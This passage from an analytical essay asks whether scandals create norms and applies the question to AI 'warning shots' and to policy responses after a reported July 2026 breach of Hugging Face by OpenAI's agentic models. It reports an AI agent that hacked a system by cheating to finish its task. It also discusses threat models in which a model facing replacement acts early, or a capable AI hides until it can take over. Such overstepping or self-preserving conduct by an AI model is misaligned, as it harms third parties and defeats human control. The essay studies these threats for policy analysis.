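The hypothesis that scandals create norms fits the table worst. If it were right, norms would have left little trace before the scandal, but nearly every lasting rule in the table left plenty. The best candidate for a created norm is NIST's promise to publish the NSA's comments on its draft standards, which has no obvious earlier version. Scandals may still have created beliefs, since many engineers learned from the Snowden documents that routine mass surveillance was affordable. Beliefs are harder to trace than draft rules, so the hypothesis may deserve slightly more credit than the table suggests.

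The selection hypothesis does much better, but it is too easy to satisfy. Almost any norm has some forerunner, and a historian who finds one can always say that the scandal "selected" it. The hypothesis becomes testable only if it predicts which proposal wins. In these cases the winner was usually the one that required the least of the organisation adopting it. Congress kept the review committees that hospitals already had and never created the independent board. Publishers applied existing consent rules to face photographs, and the journal that published the Uyghur study never ruled on whether anyone should build an ethnicity detector. USENIX Security's compulsory ethics section is a partial exception because it made work for every author, although it was probably fairly easy for the organisers to introduce.

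The power hypothesis fits Cambridge Analytica best. The data had been obtained through a platform's own interface, yet platforms ended up with more control over data than before the scandal. NIST gained the standing to reject the NSA's advice, and program committees gained a procedure for refusing unethical papers. Hardly anyone gained power after the face datasets affair, because nobody controlled the copies, and practice changed correspondingly little.

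This last result is partly true by construction, because changes score higher when someone enforces them, which favours changes backed by powerful organisations. Whether a change survives is a fairer test, and it gives the hypothesis less support, since the Copenhagen resolution and the internet researchers' guidelines have survived with nobody to enforce them. Selection seems to explain most of the content of the new rules, while power seems to explain whether anyone had to obey them.

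### Why the record may mislead

Most of these cases are famous, and scandals become famous partly by changing things. Suppose a field had 40 exposures of bad conduct, and eight of them changed a rule. If people remember all eight but only four of the other 32, then 67 percent of the remembered scandals will have changed a rule, compared with 20 percent of all 40.

The Therac-25 deaths, IBM's role in the Holocaust and the face scans at the 2001 Super Bowl had no lasting effect on research norms. There must be many more such cases that nobody has written about, so it is impossible to say how often a scandal has a lasting effect.

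Nobody can rerun 2013 without Snowden, so the nearest substitutes are cases in which much the same facts came out twice. Researchers explained the weakness in Dual EC in 2007, and newspapers exposed it in 2013. The Facebook harvest reached the press in 2015 and again in 2018. Henry Beecher criticised medical experiments in 1959 and again in 1965 and 1966. Each time, the second exposure got the response, but it also brought something new, such as internal documents, a named witness or concrete examples. These pairs show that publicity together with better evidence can move an institution, but they can't separate the effects of the two. They also suffer from selection bias, because a second exposure that failed would attract no more attention than the first.

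Rules can also change without anyone learning much. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster is not evidence of learning, since many such laws just send more money to existing programmes. Similarly, authors at security conferences now report review-board approval far more often than they weigh harms against benefits.

### The debate over warning shots

People in AI safety have argued for years about whether a harmful but survivable incident would bring strong precautions. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is hopeful. It argues that such events change institutions as well as individuals, citing Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed Americans about their lead in science. But the example fits the selection hypothesis at least as well, because Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, had made the case for federal funding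 of science twelve years before the launch.

*Preparing for a warning shot* makes a more careful case. It argues first that partial failures have become more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed. Those writers expected an AI system to seem fine until it was too late to stop it. But companies now replace their models often, so a model that expects to be replaced might act early and clumsily. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might overestimate its abilities and get caught. Second, governments are bad at regulating harms that haven't happened yet, and an incident lets them respond to a demonstrated failure. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". It claims only that preparation might improve the response,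 not that the response would be good.

Others expect people to dismiss the warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster warns only people whose view of the world already gives it meaning. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* offers some evidence for this. It reports how forecasters thought they would react to a run of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Sceptics expected to raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10 to 0.25 percent, a modest update for 100,000 deaths. This implies they thought such disasters 2.5 times as likely in futures where the feared catastrophe happens as they are overall. But people are poor at predicting their own reactions, and legislators don't need to believe in a risk of extinction to pass a law after mass deaths.

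*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, gives a reason to expect the wrong response to an AI disaster. It argues that an AI capable of destroying humanity would not make a clumsy mistake first, so any survivable disaster would come from a weaker system, and companies could blame the weakness. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a bioweapon, they might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. The supplement notes that research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted after COVID-19, although a laboratory leak was at least a possible cause of the pandemic. It also notes that the US responded to the attacks of 11 September by toppling the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some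 officials had already wanted to overthrow.

The Iraq example suggests that a shock can empower whoever has a plan, good or bad. Birkland found a subtler version of this in disaster policy, where the shift to "homeland security" after 2001 drew attention away from natural disasters and helped erode the capacity that the government lacked when Hurricane Katrina struck (Scholars Strategy Network, *Thomas A. Birkland*).

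*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, lists the conditions for an effective warning shot. The event would have to be likely, come early enough, make a visceral impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. The public would have to see AI as the cause and turn against further AI development, and a workable policy would have to be ready. The essay applies most of these conditions to several candidates and finds that each has trouble meeting at least one. It might be impossible to prove that AI had caused a pandemic, a military breakthrough would probably make generals want more AI, and an attack on critical infrastructure would probably lead people to call for AI defences. The essay concludes that, quite plausibly, no warning shot will ever bring an appropriate response. However, the response it favours is a halt to frontier development, which is much more demanding than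 any norm in the table.

### Two tests from 2026

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is the closest thing so far to a real test. The immediate damage was limited, and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that many people called the breach a warning shot. People disagreed at once over what it meant. Newspapers wrote of a "rogue" agent, while the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said it had done what it was asked to do by cheating (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Kingdon's theory is meant for situations like this, where there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*).

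Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Two days is little time to write such a bill, so drafting had probably begun before the disclosure. In September, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a narrower House bill on security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Senators from both parties also demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

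By the end of September the argument had moved to liability. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's existing law on access to computers (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley asked why the ordinary American rule that people pay for the damage they cause shouldn't apply. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

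White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* reports that by 2 December, after more incidents, members of the subcommittee were suggesting that current law might be enough. So far the breach has produced attention, many proposals and a drift towards extending familiar law. The selection hypothesis predicts this, but only four months of Birkland's two years had passed. The breach may still have an effect like that of the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, which broke a long deadlock and led to a new law the next year. Or it may resemble American school shootings, which draw enormous attention but rarely change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues use both examples. The split over China suggests that policy won't change much, while the support from both parties suggests that it will.

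An Anthropic researcher's resignation may have mattered as much as the breach. LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were reported in September to be negotiating an AI safety bill motivated largely by the resignation.

The December findings on encryption offer a second test, because the appendix to *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists "AI ruins encryption" among its candidates. The findings had no visible victims, so they fell short on visceral impact, but they did well on most of the other criteria. The companies themselves said that AI was involved, and NIST's post-quantum standards provided a ready policy. The public response was almost entirely to switch to those standards faster, and the NSA's reported request for a pause covered only research on cryptography.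 This matches the shift towards defence that the essay forecast for cyberattacks.

### Where the comparison with AI is weakest

The table can include only scandals that left people able to respond, since otherwise nobody would have recorded them. If the first serious loss of control over an AI system left nobody able to respond, the history of shocks and norms would not apply to it. The July breach is modest evidence that clumsy early failures happen, as *Preparing for a warning shot* predicted, but it doesn't show that a far more capable system would also fail clumsily.

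The comparison is also weaker because an AI company can train and sell a model without asking the review boards, publishers and program committees that did much of the enforcing in earlier cases. Cambridge Analytica is the nearest precedent. Cambridge University's ethics committees refused Kogan's request to use the data in research, but this didn't change what his company did. Courts, legislators and customers can still put pressure on AI companies, and insiders can alert them to problems, but insiders have reason to be careful after the dismissals at OpenAI.

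State secrecy makes scandals less likely and norms harder to copy. Adut argues that a wrong causes no scandal unless it is publicised, however serious it is, and Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm spreads when people can see others following it. Outsiders can't check the encryption findings or read whatever terms the companies agreed with the government. Snowden's leaks show that secrecy can fail, but the agencies had already done most of what the documents described before anyone could object.

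AI norms that take several years to settle may describe models that nobody uses any more. The slower norms in the table took seven to ten years, whereas Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and put a model of the same class on general sale two months later. The fast pace of releases could also help, since frequent incidents would let experience build up faster than it did in security research.

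*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests agreeing in advance that a certain event should count as the tipping point for action, which might save time. Company safety frameworks already work a little like this, but Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened theirs under pressure from competitors. An agreement gives little protection if its signatories can rewrite it, so the power to change it needs to belong to someone who gains nothing by relaxing it.

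### Predictions that could turn out wrong

If the computing cases are a fair guide, they support some conditional predictions about AI safety:

1. If Congress passes a law because of the July 2026 breach, it will do so by July 2028, and the law will mostly extend existing rules on liability, security standards or access to computers. A law that gave the government a new power to shut models down would count heavily against this, since it would ask far more of everyone than the alternatives.
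2. If a harm is bodily and its victims are identifiable, especially if they are children, binding rules will follow sooner than they do for loss of control. A government that capped the abilities of AI models while the danger was still hypothetical would refute this.
3. If the shared limits proposed in November 2026 are adopted but stay voluntary, at least one company will have loosened them or left within five years. They would have to survive intact, with nobody outside to enforce them, to prove this wrong.
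4. If the next serious incident is a cyberattack, the response will strengthen defences and restrict access to models, and companies and security agencies will gain control. The prediction fails if a government or a leading developer stops training more capable models for a year or more because of it.
5. If the evidence behind a norm stays secret, researchers outside the arrangement won't adopt the norm of their own accord. Independent cryptographers who began to withhold their own attacks in the way Anthropic and OpenAI did would be good evidence to the contrary.
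6. If no large incident happens, rules written in advance can still bind companies, provided that a body with power over them takes the rules up. California's law on safety frameworks is the obvious test. It fails if a company plainly breaks its framework and the state has done nothing about it by 2031.

The third prediction is probably the safest, because companies have already loosened individual promises for the reason stated there. The fifth is the least certain, because it rests on a single recent case. The first and fourth could both prove wrong after a disaster far larger than any in the table, since computing has no precedent for how legislators would respond if an AI system killed thousands of people.
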